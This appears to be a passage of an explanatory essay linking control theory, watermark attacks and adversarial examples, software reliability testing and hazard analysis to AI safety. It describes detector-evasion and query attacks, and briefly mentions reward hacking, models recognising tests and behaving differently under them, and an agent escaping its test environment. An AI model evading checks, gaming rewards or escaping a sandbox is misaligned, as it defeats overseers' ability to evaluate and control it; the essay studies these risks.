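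Without the crosswind, the plant in the crosswind example is x' = x + u, and we can control it with u = −kx. Let the cost be the integral over time of qx² + ru², where q is the weight on error and r is the weight on control effort. The controller minimises this cost when q/r = k(k − 2). A gain of 3 therefore implies that error is weighted three times as heavily as effort. The gain determines only the ratio, since weights of 3 and 1 give the same controller as weights of 300 and 100. A gain of 1.5 also keeps the plant stable, but it would require a negative q, which would reward error.

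Kalman proved that, under certain conditions, a controller is optimal for some cost function of this form only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the plant's components. In the example, that requires a gain above 2. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* that without a restriction on the form of the cost function, any controller, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost function.

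They were writing for NASA and wanted to know what a human operator is trying to optimise. Their data were inconclusive, but they also described how engineers chose a cost function in practice, by trying several until the resulting controller looked good. They wrote that the engineer "can only imperfectly fulfill" the obligation to state mathematically what counts as optimal.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met the same difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) partly avoids the difficulty. Its method may never find an expert's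 true reward function, but it learns to perform nearly as well as the expert by that function.

None of the 14 works that Abbeel and Ng cite is Kalman's paper or has "inverse optimal control" in its title. Two are studies of human arm movement, one of which models a reach as the solution to an optimisation problem, so some control theory may have reached their work through biology. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions inverse optimal control but describes it as learning which action an agent takes in each state, whereas Kalman was looking for the cost function that the actions minimise.

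The link is clearer in the control literature. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* traces the problem to Kalman and discusses it alongside inverse reinforcement learning. Its method learns a controller from an expert's demonstrations and uses Kalman's condition to keep noisy data from producing a controller that isn't optimal for any reasonable cost function. In the example above, the condition would rule out a gain of 1.5.

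## How did signal processing deal with deliberate attack?

From the 1990s, signal processing engineers had to deal with people who deliberately looked for a system's errors, whereas a chemical plant's optimiser exploits the errors in its model without anyone intending it to.

### Watermarks and pirates

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to a song, picture or film. People shouldn't notice it, but a detector given the pattern can find it. Interest in watermarking grew in the late 1990s, when people were swapping MP3s and copying DVDs, and every copy was as good as the original. *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field by some of its researchers, describes watermarking as a second line of defence behind encryption. A disc player could check for a mark before it made a copy, or a studio could put a different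 mark in each recipient's copy of a film and trace a leak.

Pirates therefore had a reason to remove the watermark. Some pirate video services blended several copies of the same stream, each with its own mark, an attack that many had considered too academic to worry about. Engineers knew how to make a mark survive compression and random noise, which they call robustness. They found that this was different from security, which is a mark's ability to survive someone trying to remove it.

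### The smallest change that works

A simple watermark detector multiplies each sample of a recording by a secret weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the detector reports that the recording is watermarked.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 samples, and the detector uses weights of +1 or −1 and reports a mark when the score is above 500. If the samples of unmarked recordings vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, only about one unmarked recording in 3.5 million will score above 500. But if a marked recording scores 600, someone who knows the weights can shift every sample by just 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Together, the 10,000 shifts lower the score by 100, to 500, and the detector no longer reports a mark.

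Random shifts of 0.01 mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by about 1. Even random shifts of 1, as large as the recording itself, would remove the mark only about one time in six.

If a score s is a sum of samples weighted by a vector w, the smallest change to the samples that brings s down to a threshold T has length (s − T)/‖w‖. With 10,000 weights, each 1 or −1, ‖w‖ is √10,000, or 100. A score 100 above the threshold therefore needs a change of length 1, which is a change of 0.01 to each sample.

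A pirate doesn't usually know the weights, but may own a player that contains the detector. Barni and colleagues describe how repeated queries can make up for this. The attacker blends a marked recording with one that the detector rejects, and keeps halving the gap between them until the blend sits on the detector's boundary. If the boundary is flat, 10,000 such points are enough to work out the weights, which takes 200,000 queries at 20 per point. Curved boundaries are harder to attack, but methods for doing so exist.

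### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make neural networks misclassify pictures by changing the pictures too slightly for people to notice. Machine learning researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an explanation that a watermarking engineer would have recognised. If a linear classifier has n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn. With the numbers above, that is 0.01 × 1 × 10,000 = 100. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding messages in innocent-looking data), but they don't mention watermarking in their related work section.

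The simplest test in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the worst direction for the classifier, raised the error rate to 99%. In another test, one kind of network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training it on adversarial examples cut that to 17.9%, but training it on random shifts of the same size only cut it to 86.2%. The paper also reported that radial basis function networks, which Leonard and Kramer had recommended for novelty detection in 1991, were less vulnerable.

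The linear explanation is only approximate for deep networks. Many of these networks are made of linear pieces, and the explanation assumes that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, and that the line between them crosses more bends than a line in a random direction. The margin formula still gives an attacker the starting direction but not the exact distance.

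### A game between attacker and defender

*Adversary-aware signal processing* (Barni, 2012), a keynote talk, listed spam filtering, photo forensics, fingerprint recognition and other fields that all faced deliberate attack but had very little contact with each other. "Same solutions are re-invented again and again", Barni complained. He said he had been surprised to learn of adversarial machine learning, a field that had existed since about 2004.

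The talk illustrates the difference between robustness and security with two sources of binary digits. One produces 90% ones, and the other produces 50%. Noise that flips a random fifth of the digits changes these shares to 74% and 50%, so a detector that sees enough digits can still tell the sources apart. An attacker who can choose which fifth to change turns ones into zeros in the first source and zeros into ones in the second. Both sources then produce 70% ones, and the detector cannot tell them apart however many digits it sees.

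*Coping with the enemy* (Barni and Perez Gonzalez, 2013) proposed a common framework for all these fields and used game theory to break the cycle of new attacks and new patches. In Barni's earlier version, the defender picks a decision rule with a limited false-alarm rate, and the attacker picks a way to alter the data within a set limit. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

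Barni solved the game for long sequences and a defender who looks only at how often each value occurs. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's best rule is to accept a sequence if its frequencies are close enough to those of the genuine source. Whether the defender wins depends on how different the sources are and how much the attacker may change the sequence. Somebody has to choose that limit, and the result may not hold if a real attacker exceeds it.

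### Huber's worst case

*Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) traces worst-case design in statistics to a 1965 paper by the Swiss statistician Peter Huber. He assumed that most readings follow a known distribution but that a fraction ε of them could be anything. A minimax test is one whose worst-case performance is as good as possible.

To find such a test, an engineer looks for the pair of allowed distributions that is hardest to tell apart, called the least favourable distributions, and builds the ordinary best test for that pair. With Barni's two sources and ε = 0.1, outliers can lower the share of ones in the first source to 81% and raise it in the second to 55%, so the engineer designs the test to tell 81% from 55%. At ε = 2/7 (about 29%), outliers can bring both shares to about 64%, and no test can guarantee better than a guess.

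For readings that can take any value, Huber's test limits each one's effect on the decision. Suppose a detector must decide whether readings with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0 or 1. The standard test adds up x − 0.5 over all readings x and decides on 1 if the total is positive. Forty readings around 0 give a total of about −20, but a single faulty reading of 50 adds 49.5 and reverses the decision. If no reading can add or subtract more than 1, the total with the faulty reading is about −12, and the test still decides on 0.

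Communications engineers adopted the method in the early 1970s to cope with bursts of radio noise. Because it allows for any outliers, it also covers an attacker who controls a few sensors, but not one who slightly changes every pixel of a picture. Later versions instead allow small errors in the whole distribution, but Fauß and colleagues warn that a test designed for too much uncertainty works badly under normal conditions.

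### Methods that moved between the fields

*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) reported that researchers in machine learning and watermarking had "worked in parallel" and developed similar attacks and defences without noticing. It showed that evading a classifier and removing a watermark are the same optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that gives the desired answer. The paper also applied three methods from one field to the other.

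Quiring and colleagues used an attack from machine learning against Broken Arrows, a watermark that its designers had published in 2008 for a public code-breaking contest. They trained a small neural network on 40,000 images, half of them watermarked, to imitate the detector. They then altered 250 watermarked images until the network no longer detected the mark, and the real detector missed it in all 250. The typical change was about 1% of the brightness range, and random noise was far less effective. Experts attacking Broken Arrows by hand had damaged the pictures less, but the neural network attack required much less knowledge of the scheme.

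Quiring and colleagues also tested a defence that machine learning researchers had used against evasion. It adds a novelty detector to the watermark detector and answers at random when an image doesn't look like a normal variation of the original. Without the defence, a query attack from 2006 removed the mark from all 50 test images. With a well-chosen threshold, the defence stopped the attack every time and never flagged an ordinary edited image as an attack. They did not report testing it against an attacker who knew about the novelty check and kept to normal-looking images.

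Quiring and colleagues used the last, a watermarking defence, to protect decision trees, simple classifiers that sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. An attacker can copy such a tree by querying it many times near its boundaries. The defence measures the share of a user's queries that fall close to a boundary and blocks the user if that share reaches a limit. Honest users in the experiment never reached it. They also let the attacker send harmless cover queries to lower the share.

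| Attacker's position | Share of the tree copied, over five datasets |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Defence, ordinary attack | 9–20% |
| Defence, 40 random cover queries per real one | 8–48%, but 100% for the smallest tree |
| The same number of cover queries, drawn from a known 10% of the training data | 29–76% |
| The same, with half the training data known | 100% |

The defence therefore makes copying slower and more expensive, but a patient attacker with inside information can still do it.

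### A clear case of separate invention

This case has the best evidence of separate invention so far, and it passes the tests of date, references and motive. Watermarking researchers were publishing query attacks by 1997, several years before adversarial machine learning existed, so they cannot have borrowed from it. They were worried about pirates, whereas machine learning researchers worried first about spammers and later about networks that failed on pictures anyone could recognise.

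Machine learning researchers came later and could have borrowed from watermarking, but the evidence suggests that they mostly didn't. Barni's surprise in 2012 is better evidence of this than a reference list, because he had nothing to gain by admitting it. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) found all the ingredients of modern query attacks on classifiers in the older watermarking papers, and called a leading attack of the time "very similar" to the 2006 watermarking attack. That leading attack needed tens of thousands of queries per image, while one of the earliest machine learning attacks of this kind had needed about a million. Machine learning researchers might have made this improvement sooner if they had read the watermarking papers.

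The separation was already ending by then. Quiring and colleagues say they revealed "previously unknown similarities", but they cite Barni and Perez Gonzalez, who had pointed out some of them five years earlier.

Signal processing and machine learning developed the idea of adversarial examples independently, and the alignment community got it from machine learning. Alignment researchers have their own reason to care about these examples. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted in 2016, a learned reward function can have them too, and a system trained on it may find them without anyone planning an attack.

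### Watermarks for AI-generated content

By 2026 parts of the fields had largely merged. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for wireless engineers, treats Huber's statistics, worst-case optimisation and adversarial training as parts of one theory. It distinguishes robustness from adaptivity with the example of driving in fog. An adaptive driver adjusts the lights as visibility changes, and a robust driver goes slowly throughout. Robust methods are for cases where engineers can't measure the conditions, but they reduce performance when conditions are good.

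Watermarking has come back because the EU and China want AI-generated content to be identifiable. The new schemes usually train one neural network to add the mark and another to find it, so they are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested attacks on marked speech and found that the attacks worked better the more the attacker knew about the detector. Many of the new detectors have no secret key, so anyone who obtains the detector can remove marks or forge them.

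*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compared two of these schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, the scheme from 2008. The tests used 200 images, marks of equal strength and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. An attacker with full access to the neural detectors could erase their marks with changes of about 0.1% of the brightness range, less than one step in an ordinary image file. Erasing the Broken Arrows mark took changes about ten times as large, even though the attacker had the secret key. When the attacker could only send queries, up to 2,000 per image, Broken Arrows again resisted much better.

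Videoseal did better than Broken Arrows against some attacks that visibly damaged the picture. Gesny and Giboulot did not test cropping or rotation, which modern schemes usually handle, and they tested only whether a detector could find a mark, while the neural schemes can carry a message of 100 bits or more. Broken Arrows is also the watermark that Quiring and colleagues had removed from every image they tried.

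## How much testing shows that a system is reliable?

When watermark designers quote a false-alarm rate of one in a million, they are describing an event that a test on 200 images would almost never produce. Reliability engineers have to make similar claims about accidents and have worked out how much testing those claims need.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs a stated function for a stated time within a stated operating envelope, the set of conditions the claim covers.

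This definition suits parts that wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A faulty program may run perfectly for years until an input triggers the fault. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, therefore call the definition "problematic" for software. The standard answer is that the program may stay the same, but its inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program mishandles one input in a million and receives ten inputs a second, it will fail about every 28 hours on average.

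### The cost of a clean record

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, an engineer needs a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

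To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure. The same rule applies to hours of operation, so showing a rate below one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The billion-hour figure comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners, and calls requirements around this level "ultra-high" dependability. The requirement is more reasonable than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has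 many critical systems.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

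### Why there is no shortcut

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the possible shortcuts. Testing many copies at once, an obvious one, would still take too long. If a flight computer has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

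Another shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs that testers have already fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

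Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily bad, so the engineer needs another long run without failures after the last fix.

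A good record is limited evidence of future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the next million. By similar reasoning, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11/12 chance of succeeding next time. That is encouraging, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far greater than one in a billion.

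Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower requirement or "give up the notion of experimental quantification". Littlewood and Strigini thought that even a team that achieved ultra-high dependability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Both papers came too early to have borrowed from alignment research. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that the one-in-a-billion requirements prompted their work.

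More modest reliability claims can be tested. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. British nuclear guidelines, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety the plant needed had to come from something other than that software. Showing that the software meets this limit takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

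### Protective layers and common causes

Reliability beyond what testing can show directly usually comes from additional layers of protection. For example, a chemical reactor might overheat once in ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to deal with it 1 time in 10, an automatic shutdown system fails 1 time in 100, and so does a relief valve. Multiplying these figures gives one explosion in a million years. Engineers could never test that number directly, but about 300 trials without a failure are enough to check a figure of 1 in 100.

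Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant channels leaves out common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent channels at once. For example, a flood might reach both backup generators, or a technician might miscalibrate every sensor in the same way. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that also hit the other channels.

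Two channels that each fail 1 time in 100 will fail together 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent. With a beta factor of 10%, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 900. Nearly all of that comes from the shared failures, so adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps.

Engineers can reduce shared physical failures with electrical isolation and separate power supplies and rooms. These measures don't protect against design errors, because every copy of a program has the same bugs. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results.

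If the versions failed independently, the system would be far more reliable than any single version. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 90 million hours. But Butler and Finelli also show that independence would be hard to confirm. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two of them failed together once in 10 million, a tester could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure, even though the system would be about 300 times less reliable than the independence assumption implied.

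### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption on programs that failed often enough for the failures to be observed. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

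Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, independently took the same shortcut of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not after a computer rounds the numbers.

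Programs can also fail together without containing identical mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and no others, each program fails 1 time in 1,000. Two programs then fail together 1 time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that these critics had misdescribed it.

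### AI models that fail together

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Five coding tools, running 23 models between them, wrote the missile program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different tools and in all three languages.

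Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting was good at overruling one bad program but much less effective against mistakes that several programs shared.

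Other tests of language models have had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

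*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Forecasts have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models, including the now old GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by about 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by about 32% if the correlation is 0.2.

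These results matter to anyone who uses one AI model to check another. The second model is a protective layer, and engineers would want to know its beta factor, the fraction of its failures that share a cause with the first model's, before multiplying the two models' failure probabilities.

### Neural networks in safety-related use

Regulators began asking about neural networks well before language models existed. In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of neural networks for the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. He found them already on sale for safety-related purposes, including cancer screening and fire detection in office buildings.

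Two years later Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed criteria for arguing that a neural network is safe. For instance, the network should behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs, and not produce hazardous outputs. They noted that nobody had an analytical method for certifying such networks, so industry mostly limited them to giving advice. Predictable, repeatable behaviour is especially hard to achieve in a network that keeps learning.

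Chen and colleagues, who worked on nuclear plant control, suggested measuring a prediction's reliability with a form of novelty detection. Their score is 1 at a training example and decays exponentially with distance from it, but it is not the probability that the prediction is right.

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, kept closer to the traditional definition. Time in that definition can be measured in miles instead of hours for a self-driving car, or for an algorithm, in the number of times another program calls it. They call their framework SMART, for the system's structure, metrics of reliability, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning.

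One model separates how often disruptive events occur from how likely each is to cause a failure. Events of type j, such as unfamiliar objects or bad sensor data, arrive at a rate λ_j, and each causes a failure with probability p_j. The total failure rate is the sum of λ_j × p_j. For example, in 1,000 miles a car might meet 10 unfamiliar objects and mishandle 2% of them, and might have 50 bursts of sensor noise and mishandle 0.1% of those. It would then fail 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 times per 1,000 miles on average. Better novelty detection could lower the 2%, but it would not change how often unfamiliar objects appear.

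Hong and colleagues also warn that an AI system may never approach perfect reliability, however long its developers test and repair it. In ordinary reliability growth models, the failure rate falls toward zero as testing and repair continue. A 1990 alternative adds a second stream of failures whose rate never falls.

### Agents, updates and expiring evidence

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend this work to AI agents, which use software tools and act over many steps. They want every reliability claim to include a definition of failure, the range of operating conditions it covers, and the supporting evidence. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when an agent stops to ask a person because the evidence is too thin.

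They sort failures into four levels:

- Component: the model makes a wrong prediction or invents a source.
- Operational loop: the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory or doesn't stop when it should.
- Conduct: the agent does something it has no authority to do.
- Network and governance: errors spread from agent to agent, or people oversee the whole arrangement badly.

One incident can involve all four. In Pan and colleagues' example from a cybersecurity test, an agent found a way out of its test environment, kept going, and affected real systems. The people in charge had supervised the environment poorly. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's while giving it as little authority as untrusted software. A separate program that the agent can't alter should check each action before it takes effect.

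They also insist on recording how much a system has done (its exposure), as well as how often it has failed. They illustrate the need for this with data on self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019, where a failure is a disengagement, in which a car leaves self-driving mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | no clear trend |
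| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | no clear trend |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Collections of AI incidents from news reports usually lack a measure of use comparable to miles driven, so they can show what goes wrong but not how often. Pan and colleagues say that suitable field records for agents do not exist yet.

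Evidence about an old version of a model may no longer hold for the new one, so they treat each update as a repair. The developer records the exact version, has someone test it independently, and compares the failure rate before and after. This applies even when an AI system has modified itself, and a person should approve any consequential change.

A developer who replaces a model every month and wants to show that each one fails less than once in 10,000 trials must run 1,000 trials a day without a failure to finish before the next replacement. Computers can easily run that many, but something has to judge the results. If the judge misses half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many trials. Using another model as the judge is risky. Kim and colleagues found that model judges tend to overrate models weaker than themselves, partly by accepting wrong answers that they would have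 given too.

### When the formula stops working

The 3/p rule assumes that p stays constant, that the trials are independent, and that they resemble real use. A model that keeps learning breaks the first assumption even if nobody releases an update. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure probability changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time they care about, which takes even more testing.

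Widely used AI can accumulate operating hours faster than aircraft can. A million copies of a model running around the clock would reach 3 billion hours in 125 days. But any failures during that time would affect the public, and the record would support the reliability claim only if the developer left the model unchanged and noticed every failure.

The prompts in a test of a language model can easily fail to be independent. Thirty thousand prompts that reword the same 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. Real use can also change after the test. Once someone publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, other people will use it, and a failure rate measured in ordinary conversations no longer applies.

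The calculation is most misleading when a model behaves differently under test, and there is some evidence that current models can recognise tests. If a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, then 30,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 300 that it did not recognise, and the developer could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, a clean record is compatible with any failure rate in real use, and running more of the same tests will not help.

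## Why do safety engineers study the whole system?

A component can pass every reliability test and still help cause an accident, because the tests check it against a specification that may be wrong for the system around it. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that safety, unlike the reliability of a component, is a property only of the whole system.

### An accident with no broken part

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, illustrate the point with an accident at an English chemical plant that Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, described in 1982. A computer ran a batch reactor, adding the catalyst to start a reaction that gave off heat and controlling the flow of cooling water that carried the heat away. If the computer detected a fault anywhere in the plant, it was supposed to sound an alarm and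 leave all the controls as they were.

One day a chemical reactor's control system received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so freezing the controls kept the flow low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the reactor's contents escaped into the air.

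Every component, including the software, had worked as specified. A more reliable computer would still have followed the same rule. The rule makes sense when the plant is running steadily, but it is dangerous for a few minutes after the catalyst is added. Noticing that danger required thinking about the gearbox, the catalyst and the cooling water together.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and nobody could drive off until enough tow trucks arrived.

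Reward hacking is similar, since a system that maximises its stated reward is also working as specified. Conversely, a system can be unreliable without being unsafe. For example, a reactor that shuts down whenever a sensor flickers may still be perfectly safe.

### Three ways to search for hazards

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. The main methods are easiest to compare by applying them to the same example.

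Suppose a neural network controls the cooling valve of a reactor that should run at 80°C. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, which rewarded it for keeping the reactor near 80°C and penalized it for using water. It reads the reactor's temperature and feed rate. An operator adds the catalyst by hand and can take over the valve. Above 150°C the mixture decomposes and could burst the vessel.

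**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** dates from the US military in the late 1940s. Engineers go through the parts one at a time and list how each can fail and what would follow. They then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A valve that sticks shut might score 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, and a temperature sensor that reads low might score 9 × 2 × 7 = 126. This can mislead, because a deadly failure (10 × 2 × 4) can get the same score as a trivial one (2 × 8 × 5).

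FMEA works well for hardware that breaks. For the network, the obvious entry is "gives the wrong output", but engineers can't learn from that when or why it will happen. Fault trees, which work backwards from an accident through combinations of failures, have the same problem. Leveson and Stephanopoulos complain that many of them contain a useless box labelled "Software Fails".

**The hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** came from the chemical industry. Rausand (2005) dates its basis to work at ICI in 1963, and Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, say that it became standard after the Flixborough explosion of 1974. A team of specialists takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each deviation, they look for causes and consequences:

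| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NO cooling flow | The water pump stops | The temperature climbs towards 150°C |
| LESS cooling flow | A filter slowly clogs | The network opens the valve further, which hides the clog until the valve can open no more |
| LATE cooling | The real valve moves more slowly than the simulated one | The network overcorrects and the temperature swings |
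| Feed AS WELL AS an impurity | A supplier changes its process | The reaction gives off more heat than the network ever met in training |

HAZOP finds much more than broken parts. But it looks for departures from what the designers intended, so it can easily miss a hazard in the intended design, like the rule that froze the controls in Kletz's accident. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the method relies on the team's judgement, and that its formal structure gives people a false sense that they have covered everything.

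In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extended the guide words to how a network is made. "Less" can then mean too little data as well as too little water. For the reactor, that might prompt someone to ask whether the training data included summer days, when the cooling water is warm. Qi and colleagues tried the method on an underwater robot that docks itself, and traced low accuracy in its vision system to possible causes such as labelling mistakes and missing data.

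**Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** is Leveson's own method. The analysts decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of feedback loops that show who or what controls what. The drawing includes operators, and can include managers and regulators. For every command in it, the analysts ask in which situations the command could be unsafe, and there are four kinds of unsafe control action. Here they are for the command "open the cooling valve":

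| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The operator adds a second dose of catalyst and the network leaves the valve alone |
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The network cools the reactor hard at start-up, so unreacted feed builds up and later reacts all at once |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The valve opens when the reaction is already producing heat faster than the water can remove it |
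| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The network closes the valve once the temperature is back at 80°C, although much of the feed has yet to react |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. In the case of the second dose of catalyst, the operator assumes that the network will handle it. But the network receives no information about catalyst, and in the simulator every batch got a single dose at the start. The reactor overheats even though the sensor, valve and network all work.

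Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but the claim covers only the ways a command can be unsafe, not the situations in which it could be. An analyst who never thinks of a second dose will not find this hazard with STPA either.

### Does STPA find more?

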